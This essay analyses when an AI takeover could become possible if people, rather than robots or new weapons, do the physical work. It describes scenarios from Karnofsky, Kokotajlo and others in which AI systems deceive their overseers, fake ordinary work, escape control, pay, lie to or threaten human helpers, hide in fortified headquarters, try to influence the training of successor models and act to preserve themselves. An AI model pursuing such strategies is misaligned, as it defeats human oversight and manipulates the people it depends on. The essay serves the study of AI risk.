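# AI takeover timelines if people, not robots or new weapons, do the physical work

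## Why do forecasts of AI takeover depend on who does the physical work?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world against humanity's will. According to Computer Weekly, the International AI Safety Report 2026 concluded that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of human control, and that there was too little evidence to tell when they might. Many researchers still try to estimate the date, because it determines how much time is left to prepare.

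AI systems are programs running on computers in data centres. They can write, calculate, plan and send messages, but somebody or something else has to lift, dig, weld and drive. Controlling the world takes a great deal of this physical work, so anyone who puts a date on takeover has to assume, often without saying so, who or what will do it. Many forecasters assume takeover must wait for robots that match a manual worker or for inventions beyond the reach of human science. If people could do the work instead, takeover might come sooner, because people are already available.

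### What counts as takeover

Under the definition above, people may survive an AI takeover or die in it. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes the danger in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) as AI systems choosing to "wholly disempower the humans who are trying to control them", and disempowered people can be alive. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, prefers the word "defeat" in his 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, by which he means that people could be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". Enslavement and containment are not extinction, and enslaved people can still do physical work.

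Extinction is harder to bring about than takeover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from "permanent human disempowerment", in which humanity loses meaningful influence over its long-term course and any realistic way of regaining it, perhaps while people go on living in material comfort. This category is wider than takeover in one respect, since it also covers societies that gradually hand over authority without a fight. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an argument that AI could cause extinction needs extra steps, because people live across the globe in very different circumstances and some might adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. It has to explain why nobody manages to intervene, and then why survival and adaptation fail. A scientist at RAND, an American policy research organisation, likewise argues in Scientific American's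 *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that killing everyone would not be easy.

AI systems that still rely on people for electricity and repairs would destroy themselves by killing those people. Human extinction therefore requires what the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machines that could keep running and multiplying if every human died. Takeover may not require self-sufficiency, and Cotra wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in January 2026 that she finds it plausible that AI systems could keep robust control of the world while still depending on people for key physical tasks.

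The likelihood of an AI takeover depends on whether it is possible, meaning that AI systems would succeed if they tried, and on whether any AI would try. In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky isolates the first question by asking readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people keep designing AI systems that band together to overthrow humanity, and then asking who would win. Whether an AI would try depends on its goals. The usual worry is that resources, freedom of action and continued operation are useful for many goals, so a system might pursue them without any hostility. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that this could happen but deny that every capable AI must behave this way. A forecaster estimating the likelihood of takeover also has to guess what people will do to prevent or defeat an attempt.

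These dates mark the earliest point at which an AI takeover could happen. It may happen much later or never.

Cotra considered forecasting when "AI systems could take over the world if they were working together", but found this too confusing, partly because it is unclear what counts as takeover. She chose self-sufficiency because it has a clearer test, which is whether the AI population would keep growing if everyone died. But if AI systems could rule while people kept the power stations running, takeover would become possible before self-sufficiency, and a forecast based on self-sufficiency would put that date too late. Cotra recognizes this problem and warns in Planned Obsolescence against waiting for an obviously self-sufficient AI before putting safeguards in place.

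### Building, carrying, repairing and guarding

A data centre's chips draw power from a grid that needs constant maintenance, and the chips and buildings eventually need replacing. Expanding computing capacity also requires a supply chain that today depends on people. Cotra traces this chain back to mining high-purity quartz, which has to be turned into silicon wafers and etched into chips, and she includes the work of putting up buildings and adding new sources of power.

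A takeover requires additional physical work. People can walk into a server hall and switch it off, which Karnofsky grants would make things harder for hostile AI systems, so someone or something has to guard the building or hide its real purpose. To overcome armies and police forces, AI systems would also need equipment that somebody has built and delivered, or control over equipment that people already operate.

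An AI attempting a takeover could get physical work done by general-purpose robots, by technology from superhuman science, or by people. A general-purpose robot can do most manual tasks that a person can, unlike a welding arm, which does a single job. Superhuman science is research by AI that produces things human researchers could not produce in any comparable time. Microscopic machines that copy themselves are a common example of the technology it might produce. A human helper is anyone who does physical work that serves an AI's plan, knowingly or not. Helpers could be employees on ordinary wages, victims of deception or threats, or willing supporters.

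Much of the published reasoning assumes that machines will do the physical work. The best-known version is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes an AI with "cognitive superpowers". *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, lists six of them: amplifying its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation.

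His scenario begins with researchers building a "seed" AI that becomes steadily more helpful at improving itself. Eventually it does most of that work alone, and its intelligence explodes. The AI then prepares in secret by making a long-term plan, pretending to be nice and, if necessary, escaping human control. Finally it acts openly, perhaps killing people first to remove opposition. In the summary in Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay, the AI's abilities include developing advanced weapons that are quick and cheap to build yet powerful enough to overpower human militaries.

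People do have a role in this argument. Bostrom's list includes social manipulation, which an AI could use to win support, among other things, and Karnofsky's summary mentions wealth in the hands of "human allies". But the argument relies heavily on inventions that no human laboratory could match. A forecaster who depends on those inventions can't expect a takeover until AI is far beyond human ability.

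The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, questions whether such an AI would be so powerful. He objects to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed to the comparatively small growth in brain size that gave humans their dominance. Davis answers that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared had no such effect, and asks whether a supercomputer might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse. If he is right, decisive inventions could take a very long time. That would weaken Bostrom's scenario more than it would weaken one in which a takeover needs no new inventions.

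More recent work focuses on robots. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) study a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They think a faster loop would let AI overthrow humanity sooner, other things being equal, because "many routes to AI takeover go via AI controlling new physical infrastructure". They say this only in passing, in what they call a rough research note, and "many" leaves room for routes that don't need new infrastructure. On the routes that do, the date of takeover depends on when the infrastructure is built, which they expect to lag behind advances in AI's cognitive abilities.

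One of their reasons is that cognitive work, especially in AI research, covers a narrower range of tasks than physical work. Another is that it produces documents and meeting notes that developers can use to train an AI, whereas data about physical tasks is expensive to gather. Cognitive work also avoids many of the frictions of the real world. Finally, robots would take longer to deploy in large numbers, since a company that has trained a powerful AI can run millions of copies at once, while building millions of even a perfect humanoid robot would take years.

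Yet Davidson and Hadshar also expect a period before the robots arrive when AI directs human labourers, since this requires only advances in cognition. They expect this to raise output but do not consider whether it would be enough for a takeover.

### How a milestone becomes a date

To make a timeline forecast, a forecaster picks an event and estimates the probability that it will have happened by each year. The median forecast is the date at which that probability reaches 50%.

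*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), an interview in the magazine Asterisk, gives two very different forecasts of when AI will become self-sufficient. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics and self-driving cars, gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years, and his median is 50 years. He also gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens, which his median alone doesn't show. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within 10 years, which puts her median in the coming decade.

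Forecasters often change their median dates because of new evidence. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tracks a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In a 2026 update, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median for this same milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the group had switched to a newer set of measurements of what AI systems can do.

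A forecaster can change a predicted takeover date without new evidence by deciding that a different capability would be enough. The capability that a forecaster thinks would make takeover possible is the enabling milestone. An exchange between Cotra and Lee shows how much the choice of milestone can matter. Cotra asked Lee about a weaker milestone than self-sufficiency, in which people with cameras and earpieces do physical work that an AI directs. He thought an AI could run a whole society that way "a decade or longer" before robots could do everything that people do at a reasonable cost. His answer assumes willing workers, though he doubts that people would accept the arrangement. Running a society that cooperates is surely easier than conquering one that resists, so his answer should not be read as an estimate for takeover.

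A little notation makes the dependence exact. Let *C* be the date at which AI is competent enough to plan and direct a takeover. Let *R*, *S* and *P* be the dates at which robots, superhuman science and people, respectively, could supply enough physical work. Takeover needs the competence and at least one source of labour, so it becomes possible at

*T* = max(*C*, min(*R*, *S*, *P*)).

A forecast that assumes AI must wait for robots or decisive inventions leaves out *P*, the date when people could do the physical work. Including *P* can make the takeover date, *T*, earlier or leave it unchanged, but never later. It makes *T* earlier only if people could do the work before robots or decisive inventions could, and if both of those would arrive after *C*, the date when AI is competent enough. If either arrived as soon as AI was competent enough, human helpers would save no time. The formula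 uses a single *C*, but *C* probably differs by route, since managing a workforce may take less ability than inventing a weapon that no human could invent.

Putting median dates straight into the formula can give the wrong median for a takeover. Suppose that *C* and *R* are independent, and that each has an even chance of falling before 2035. The chance that both fall before then is one half times one half, or 25%, so the median for a takeover that needs both is later than 2035. If a takeover needs only one of two independent sources of labour, and each has an even chance of being ready by 2035, the chance that at least one is ready by then is 75%, so the median date for the first to be ready is before 2035. Real dates are not independent, since rapid progress in AI would probably speed up robotics and science as well, and this makes both effects smaller.

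If people do the physical work, the natural candidate for the milestone that makes takeover possible is remote-worker AI, meaning an AI that can do whatever a competent person can do from a computer with an internet connection. It could hire, persuade, instruct and pay people, but it could not do physical work itself. Would that be enough, and if so, how many years earlier would takeover become possible than in a forecast that requires robots or superhuman science?

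## Why might an AI no more capable than a remote worker be enough?

Holden Karnofsky argued in a 2022 Cold Takes essay that AI systems no cleverer than people might be able to defeat humanity if there were enough of them. Each would be a remote-worker AI, which might write software or negotiate a contract by email. They would win by outnumbering people and controlling more resources, whereas Bostrom's AI wins by inventing things that nobody else can. Karnofsky compares them to a huge and fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who set out to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

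His scenario begins when a company trains one AI of this kind and uses the same computing power to run several hundred million copies. The copies earn money, which pays for more copies. They also recruit human allies, who help them acquire property where nobody can switch them off. There they build enough strength to overpower everyone else.

Remote workers vary widely in ability, and Karnofsky has the most capable ones in mind. His essay compares the AI copies to unusually well-paid people, including scientists, software engineers and financial traders. In a podcast interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he describes them as equal to "the most capable humans". Forecasts of when AI can replace an average office worker are therefore about a weaker AI than the one in his argument.

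### How many copies could run?

Karnofsky takes his numbers from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report. Cotra estimates how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy by comparison with biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs. Training such an AI takes far more computation than running it, and once it is trained, the developer can run as many copies as its chips allow.

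The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Karnofsky assumes that training takes about 10³⁰ FLOP and that each copy needs about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. Dividing the first number by the second gives the running time that the training computation would buy:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years.

Chips that could train the AI in one year could therefore run about 300 million copies of it for a year. Karnofsky counts that as more than 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, and more than 100 times the US armed forces, including reserves. The copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population, which he puts at about 5 billion, and this falls within his range of 5–10%. They could probably do more work than that share suggests, because software can run all 8,760 hours of the year, while a full-time employee works about 2,000.

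Both inputs are uncertain. Karnofsky's figure for the computation needed to run a copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and his figure for training is ten times the computation she expected to be available in 2036, the year of his scenario. With her central estimate for running and his figure for training, the same division gives about 30 million copies. If the training computation were also ten times smaller, the result would be about 3 million.

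Karnofsky notes that Cotra's central assumptions together would produce more copies than his, because they imply a later arrival and a larger training run. If developers instead reach remote-worker AI early, with a much smaller training run, the chips from that run will support fewer copies. A developer may own more chips than it uses for one training run, but the argument from the number of copies is still weakest for the earliest dates.

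In 2025 no developer was close to Karnofsky's assumptions. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running its models. These could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a day, so 10³⁰ FLOP would take them about 270 years.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, then estimates how many human workers this hardware equals. OpenAI's GPT-5 was generating roughly 19 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) a day. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so by this measure OpenAI's hardware equals 80 million people. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour, which lowers the figure to between 2.4 million and 24 million. Combining the two methods,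 Epoch AI estimates 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing the hardware's computing power by a common estimate for the human brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, gives only about 100,000.

All these numbers apply only to tasks that AI could already do, so OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees in 2025. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, gets a similar figure of 6.8 million, but that is for the whole world, so it does little to confirm the estimate for OpenAI.

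Anthropic reported in 2026 that about 30,000 AI agents were running at a time on its main internal research platform, a ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's 300 million. The count is a poor guide to the most Anthropic could run, because it covers only one internal platform and excludes agents run by customers.

### Would the copies multiply?

On recent hardware, the number of copies of the first remote-worker AI might be closer to a small country's workforce than to 5% of humanity's. Karnofsky could accept this, because he treats the first copies as a starting point. They could earn money to rent more chips, and research how to run AI more efficiently. Doubling efficiency allows twice as many copies to run on the same chips. Karnofsky tells Wiblin and Harris that if the doubled workforce can then double efficiency again, the process may continue for a long time. He grants that experiments and construction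 would slow some of it down.

Renting chips might be easier at first than later. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the leading developers probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so a lot of hardware is outside their data centres. Their share may grow a lot within a few years. Further expansion, even of an AI population that is only software, would then depend on how fast people can do the physical work of building chips and data centres.

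Putting hundreds of millions of new workers to use is also hard. Somebody has to divide up the work and check that the parts fit together, and a manager given a million extra staff would not know what to do with most of them. Copies could help by managing other copies, but a new drug or machine would still need prototypes, trials, a regulator's approval and customers. Software and financial trading avoid most of these delays, so the copies' early income would probably have to come from a few industries like these. Rival companies might also have similar AI within a year or two.

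Karnofsky says little about governments in his 2036 scenario, and companies might be able to pay for its training run without them. At 2021 prices, about a dollar per 10¹⁷ FLOP, the run would cost $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output, which would seem to require state funding. But the price has been falling, and if it halves every two and a half to four years, the run would cost between about $160 billion and $740 billion in 2036. Spending on AI infrastructure is near $1 trillion a year, by Epoch AI's figure.

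Governments could still take over AI projects for military reasons, and it isn't obvious whether this would make an AI takeover harder or easier. States competing over AI might sabotage one another's projects before any of them had hundreds of millions of copies. They might also put their AI in fortified sites with independent power supplies and armed guards. If that AI were disloyal, its human owners would have built it a safe base without its having to deceive them. I think this is more a reason to expect Karnofsky's scenario to unfold differently than a reason to expect it to fail.

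### People at the start, machines at the end

Human allies matter in the Cold Takes scenario because AI copies on known servers are vulnerable. If everyone realised what the AI systems were doing, people could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. The AI systems therefore need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", meaning property where they can safely run servers and factories. Allies could rent or buy it in their own names, so the authorities might not notice anything odd. Some allies might help because of threats or lies, and others because they expected the AI systems to win and to treat their friends well.

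Restricting the number of AI systems wouldn't necessarily prevent a takeover. Karnofsky, borrowing an image from the researcher Carl Shulman, compares a world full of rentable computers to "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". In such a world, one AI that escapes control and finds a few helpers can pay to run copies of itself, and to outsiders the operation could look like an ordinary trading firm.

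In Karnofsky's account, people start the plan, and robots or new weapons finish it. He expects the AI systems to end up with enough robots and military equipment, or powerful enough new weapons, to defeat everyone else. In the previous section's formula, his early stages depend on *P*, the date when people could do the work, and his last stage depends on *R* or *S*, the dates for robots and superhuman science. If the last stage has to wait for *R* or *S*, using people earlier does not bring the takeover date forward.

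The last stage could require less. Human workers could build the robots, and Karnofsky suggests that some might do so without knowing that AI systems could take control of the machines. AI systems might also hack enough computers to disable or command other people's weapons. People already build, fuel and repair those weapons, so this route would require no new factories, but the maintenance crews would have to keep working. Karnofsky also mentions pressuring political leaders or making a deal with a government, but only as ways for AI systems to get a headquarters. He doesn't work out a version in which people do the physical work to the end.

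### Conquest with local allies

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), by the AI Futures Project forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, comes closer to such a version. It looks at three conquests in which a small force won mainly with other people's soldiers.

Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer an Aztec empire of several million people. In his final, successful assault on the capital two years later, about 1,000 Spanish troops made up around 1% of his army. The rest were between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, many of whom resented Aztec rule. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured the emperor at a meeting, and governed through him and later through puppet rulers. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, and with local allies he captured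 strategic ports around the Indian Ocean between 1506 and 1513, sometimes against opponents with more cannons.

Better weapons helped Cortés conquer Mexico, but Kokotajlo doubts that they were enough. He thinks 500 local warriors would not have conquered it if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and gone home. He suggests that the Europeans also had an advantage in strategy and diplomacy because they had done this sort of thing before. They knew whom to ally with and when they could get away with breaking a promise.

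He concludes that a takeover might look more like humans fighting other humans who have AI advisers than like humans fighting robots. In that scenario, the advised side wins and the AI advisers become the real rulers, relying on obedient people to suppress everyone else. He adds that this might need no new physical technology. If he is right, *P* could be enough by itself.

In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes the argument as an answer to a simplistic model of how a military takeover would work. It is a good argument against the view that a conqueror must begin with more power than all its opponents combined. But the analogy has several problems as evidence that remote-worker AI could conquer the world.

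The reasons for the conquistadors' success are disputed. In *Predictions/questions about conquistadors*, a follow-up to his original post, Kokotajlo admits that he had read only Wikipedia articles for the original. After readers objected that smallpox explained much of the conquerors' success, he added a caveat limiting his claim to times of chaos and disruption. He withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories. World History Encyclopedia credits the conquerors' superior weapons, above all their armoured cavalry, as well as disciplined tactics and "significant aid from indigenous allies". This supports Kokotajlo on the allies but gives the weapons more weight than he does.

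Albuquerque's conquests are the best evidence that Europeans could win without the help of disease, since no plague helped the Portuguese. But he wanted only ports and left the inland empires alone. Cortés and Pizarro did bring down empires, but epidemics helped them both, and Pizarro also arrived during a civil war. Even then, Spain did not fully control Peru until 1572.

The conquerors could also use physical force themselves. Cortés's 500 men could guard a hostage or fight an ally who changed sides, and they had little choice about staying loyal because he had destroyed their ships. An AI would need people to do all of this from the first day, and it would have no force of its own to discipline them. It could pay them, mislead them or threaten them from a distance, but that seems to give it less control than Cortés had over his men.

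The biggest problem with applying Kokotajlo's conquests to a remote-worker AI is that his conquerors had more relevant experience than their opponents. He concedes that no AI will have practised taking over the world, and suggests that greater intelligence might make up for this. But a remote-worker AI is by definition no more intelligent than the best people working against it, so its advantage would have to come from numbers or from being software. Epoch AI points out that millions of digital workers could learn from their work in parallel and share what they learn, which no human army can do. That might help an AI as much as experience helped the Spaniards, but we can't learn whether it would from the conquests.

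The behaviour of Cortés's allies is the part of the comparison that best applies to AI. The Tlaxcalans, his most important partners, had their own reasons for fighting the Aztecs, and the Spanish later broke their treaties with their allies. People who want to defeat a rival might likewise accept help from an AI without wanting it to rule.

### Could people switch the copies off?

Karnofsky says in Cold Takes that a headquarters could hold a huge population in a fairly small space, perhaps underground. We can check this against the hardware estimates above. By Epoch AI's figures, one H100-equivalent running OpenAI's models performs about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, enough for two or three of Karnofsky's copies. Running 300 million copies would take around 125 million such chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone would need nearly 90 gigawatts, about as much as 90 large nuclear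 reactors produce. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million workers implies about 15 per chip, but 300 million copies would still need 14 gigawatts.

Nobody could hide that with present chips. But a headquarters of 10,000 copies would need about 4,000 chips and 3 megawatts by the first method, the size of a small commercial data centre. So a secret base could house a competent planning staff, but most of the copies would have to stay on servers that people know about.

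Karnofsky expects most copies to behave well at work and wait, or to fake ordinary activity while using their employer's machines for something else. To switch them off, people would first have to realise that something was wrong, and then give up systems that much of the economy relied on. He thinks it could stay unclear for a long time how dangerous an AI headquarters was, and that governments might hesitate to attack one that could hit back, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

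I find this reply more convincing for a gradual loss of control than for an open fight. Once fighting started, governments would have strong reason to accept the economic damage and cut power to the known sites. AI systems that depended on people for electricity would then need enough helpers in the right places to stop governments from doing so.

### AI on the defenders' side

Karnofsky argued in 2022 that once AI systems are willing to work together against humanity, the defenders' own AI systems are no use because they are on the other side. He therefore thought that even if many companies and governments have AI, the outcome depends on the total number and resources of AI systems compared with those of people.

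Karnofsky's conclusion follows only because he assumes that nearly all AI systems are disloyal and willing to cooperate. In a later interview, recorded in July 2025 for 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he considers cases where that assumption fails. If only some companies take precautions, their AI could detect and counter rogue systems, and he notes that the side with 90% of the resources usually wins. Earlier, with Wiblin and Harris, he had imagined a future in which safe AI systems outnumber dangerous ones, much as law-abiding people outnumber criminals.

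This objection weakens the case for takeover by remote-worker-level AI more than the case for takeover by superintelligence. A single AI far more capable than every rival might defeat them all, but an AI that can only win by outnumbering its opponents loses that advantage if they have just as many copies of an equally capable AI.

### Would the copies act together?

Copies of a single AI would have the same training and probably similar goals, and each could predict fairly well what the others would do, which human conspirators can rarely do. Similar goals do not guarantee cooperation, though, because two identical copies that each want to be in charge would be in conflict.

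Different AI systems would have more trouble coordinating. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he guessed many of the obstacles to a takeover would involve coordination, for instance between AI systems at different companies. He still thought people would be in serious trouble if almost all AI systems were attempting a takeover, even for different reasons, and especially if they were far beyond human ability. In 2023, he had been more doubtful about weaker systems. He told Wiblin and Harris that near-human AI might not coordinate well or reliably overcome people, and might end up cooperating with them.

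Kokotajlo sees conflict between AI systems as less of an obstacle to takeover. The conquerors he describes fought one another constantly. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought a civil war in the middle of conquering Peru. They won anyway, so perhaps rival AI systems could too. But Kokotajlo adds that the Spaniards were presumably united in the ways that mattered.

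Rivalry among AI systems might also bring a takeover attempt forward. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* describes a faction of AI systems that grows stronger by waiting but risks letting another faction strike first. Being able to count on human supporters could lead such a faction to move sooner, so the first attempt might come before any faction is strong enough to be confident of winning.

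Armies, intelligence agencies and multinational companies employ huge numbers of skilled people who can do physical work as well as use computers, and none has taken over the world. Empires with millions of soldiers have tried to conquer much of it, and other powers stopped them. These failures are a reason to doubt that the same number of equally capable AI programs would succeed without weapons.

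Karnofsky's best answer is that a group of AIs could copy its most talented members overnight, or double its numbers by improving its software, which no human organisation can do. The copies also have no families to protect and may never doubt the cause. But these advantages apply only to the AIs in the conspiracy. If the plan relies on people for physical work, anyone who knows about it can report it, as with any human plot. Helpers who don't know what they are working for can't reveal the plan, but they will only do jobs that look innocent.

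### Whether an AI would attack at the first opportunity

In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky suggests that in many ways the best plan for a hostile AI is to do nothing but be helpful and honest while people give it more and more responsibility and make it more capable. By the time it acted, there would be little left to fight over. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, so he has a financial interest in how people see AI companies.

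The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objects to that plan because companies replace their models often, so a model that waits may be replaced by one with different goals. Karnofsky agrees that this could give the AI a deadline. He thinks an early AI would therefore concentrate on influencing the training of later ones. He considers a mass attack with a biological weapon one of its worst options, because it would turn everyone against AI without putting the AI in charge.

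He also describes how such an AI might gain human support in the meantime. It could make friends and complain, perhaps truthfully, that people treat AI unfairly, until it had a small political movement behind it. He worries about a future in which 1% or 10% of the population has an AI companion and will do whatever it asks. One per cent of the world's population is about 80 million people. But in the same interview he plays down persuasion as a threat, saying that AI had changed the opinions people report in studies far more than what they do.

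Waiting delays a takeover and may also make human helpers less important. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that he pictured a gap of months or years between near-human AI and very powerful AI that rapidly advances science and technology. If the gap is only a few months, an AI that waits will soon have better options than hiring people, and an AI that doesn't wait can take over at most a few months sooner.

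## Which catastrophes are possible while AI still needs people, and how many people?

An AI that still needs people for physical work can't kill them all without losing the labor it depends on, which rules out some catastrophes until it is self-sufficient. Cotra's test for self-sufficiency, in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), starts from existing machines and factories and requires the AI population to keep copying itself indefinitely.

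### From power stations to chip factories

The AI systems would first have to stay switched on, with machines doing all the repairs. They could grow for a while by making their software more efficient, but Cotra expects those gains to run out. After that, they could grow only by running the whole supply chain for new hardware themselves. If they kept growing, they would also have to find new materials and sources of power as the old ones ran short. They might have to cope with their own pollution, and with rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

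AI systems that could keep themselves running for centuries without expanding would fail this test, even though they would outlive humanity. So the date of self-sufficiency is, if anything, a late estimate of when an AI could kill everyone and survive.

An AI could also have the skills to pass the test and still fail it. It might know how to run a power grid, but if everyone died while people were still doing the work, it might not manage to build the robots it needed before the electricity failed. Cotra thinks this makes little difference to when AI will pass, because she expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own production as soon as they can. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. But she expects a period when nobody is sure whether the last few human jobs are essential.

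In January 2026, Cotra wrote that there might be a self-sufficient AI population within five years. She thinks it more likely than not within ten years, by early 2036. For that forecast, she assumes that companies automate physical and software work in parallel and that AI becomes much more intelligent overall. Lee's median is around 2076. In a debate, the two disagreed about how soon robots would be cheap and reliable enough, and about how quickly AI far cleverer than people could invent an alternative to robots.

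### Why killing everyone early would be suicide

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, says an AI that kills everyone too soon could be committing "murder-suicide". Data centre processors last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, with only a few key companies at each step.

An AI would stop at once without electricity but could run for years without new chips. So before killing everyone, a self-preserving AI would need a power supply that machines could maintain. It would not strictly need working chip factories, only good reason to think it could learn to make chips before the old ones wore out. AI Impacts answers that such an AI would be risking its future on skills it had never tested. If it tested them first, people would probably notice, because a semiconductor industry is much harder to hide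 than bad intentions. One commenter objects that the post exaggerates the obstacles because it never considers how an AI would try to overcome them. For instance, the AI could stockpile spare chips to give itself more time. That seems right, but an AI with long-term goals would still have little reason to take the risk if it could avoid it by waiting a few years.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of people's arguments about AI risk, describes a sceptic who finds AI's dependence on people reassuring. The sceptic expects superintelligence to arrive before AI can survive without human infrastructure, and argues that if such an AI brought down civilisation, it would die out too, while some people would survive. This is a reasonable argument against early extinction, but it doesn't address the possibility of an AI that keeps civilisation running and rules it.

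### What the engineers know

How long an AI would take to learn chipmaking depends largely on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up on the job and never write down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know very specific things, such as the settings that stop one particular machine from going wrong.

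dnhkng, in *The Silicon Leash*, a post on a personal blog, supports this with a comparison of two chipmakers, TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea. They buy the same equipment and have comparable research budgets. By the blog's figures, which deserve some caution, more than 90% of the chips from TSMC's 3-nanometre process worked in 2025, against about 50% of Samsung's. dnhkng attributes the difference to decades of unwritten experience, and concludes that a superintelligence would need the cooperation of human experts for at least 10 to 20 years.

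The comparison shows that experience is valuable, but not that an AI would fail without it. A factory where half the chips work still makes more than half as many good chips as one where 90% do. An AI could survive with that lower output if it had no competitors, though a company that had them might not.

Lee's thought experiment is harder to answer, because it removes all the experts at once. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI to do the factory work, because automating it is profitable. She also says a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee isn't sure automation would be that profitable, since the factories might not run much faster without their staff. Clara Collier, who led the discussion, added that suppliers further up the chain may have less incentive to automate than the chipmakers.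 Cotra guesses that general-purpose robots would take over those jobs, so her answer depends partly on her optimism about robots.

Tacit knowledge is much less of an obstacle to a takeover that relies on human labour, because an AI doesn't have to learn what the engineers in Taiwan know if they keep coming to work.

### Extinction has to wait for machines

Let *T* again be the date at which takeover becomes possible, and let *M* be the date at which machines of any kind could first keep the AI running without people. If an AI kills everyone and survives, it has also taken over, so it needs everything that takeover needs as well as the machines. The earliest date for extinction by a self-preserving AI, *X*, therefore satisfies

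*X* ≥ max(*T*, *M*).

Human helpers can make *T* earlier, but they can't replace the machines in *M*, because those machines have to work after the helpers are dead. If self-sufficiency is a good proxy for *M*, this kind of extinction can't happen until about 2036 by Cotra's median estimate and about 2076 by Lee's, however many people are willing to help an AI before then. Takeover could happen before either date, because it may not require self-sufficiency.

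People could still affect *M* indirectly by building the machines. Cotra notes that AI systems might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into providing the infrastructure, perhaps in secret. The AI does this in *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others. An AI that had already taken over could openly order people to build the infrastructure.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI trying to preserve itself may find it rational to end its dependence on people, because the people who keep it running can also switch it off. Human survival under such an AI could therefore be temporary. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, points out in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI in firm control could take as long as it liked to cause human extinction.

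### An AI that does not care whether it survives

An AI indifferent to its own survival would have no reason to spare the people who maintained it. AI Impacts accepts that advanced AI may have no long-term goals, in which case the prospect of destroying itself by killing its maintainers would not deter it. But without long-term goals it would also have less reason to seek power or kill anyone. The worrying case is a more unusual AI, perhaps built deliberately, that aims at human extinction and needs nothing afterwards.

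RAND's 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that even this AI would need machines. The research team studied nuclear war, disease and deliberate heating of the climate, and asked only whether an AI that tried to kill everyone could succeed. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, explains in Scientific American that the AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
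- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to get people's help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to carry on without people to support it

A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Even an AI with no wish to live would have to find and kill the survivors to cause extinction, after society had begun to collapse. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the RAND report predicts that the infrastructure AI depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died.

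RAND and Cotra both conclude that an AI would need machines, but Cotra's AI needs them to keep running without people, while RAND's needs them to kill the last survivors. An AI indifferent to its own survival could do without chip factories, since it would have to run only until those survivors were dead, so it might be able to act before AI was self-sufficient. But human helpers alone would not be enough. In the disease scenario, RAND allows that an AI could act on the physical world through either people or capable robots, but the people would not be around to help kill the last survivors.

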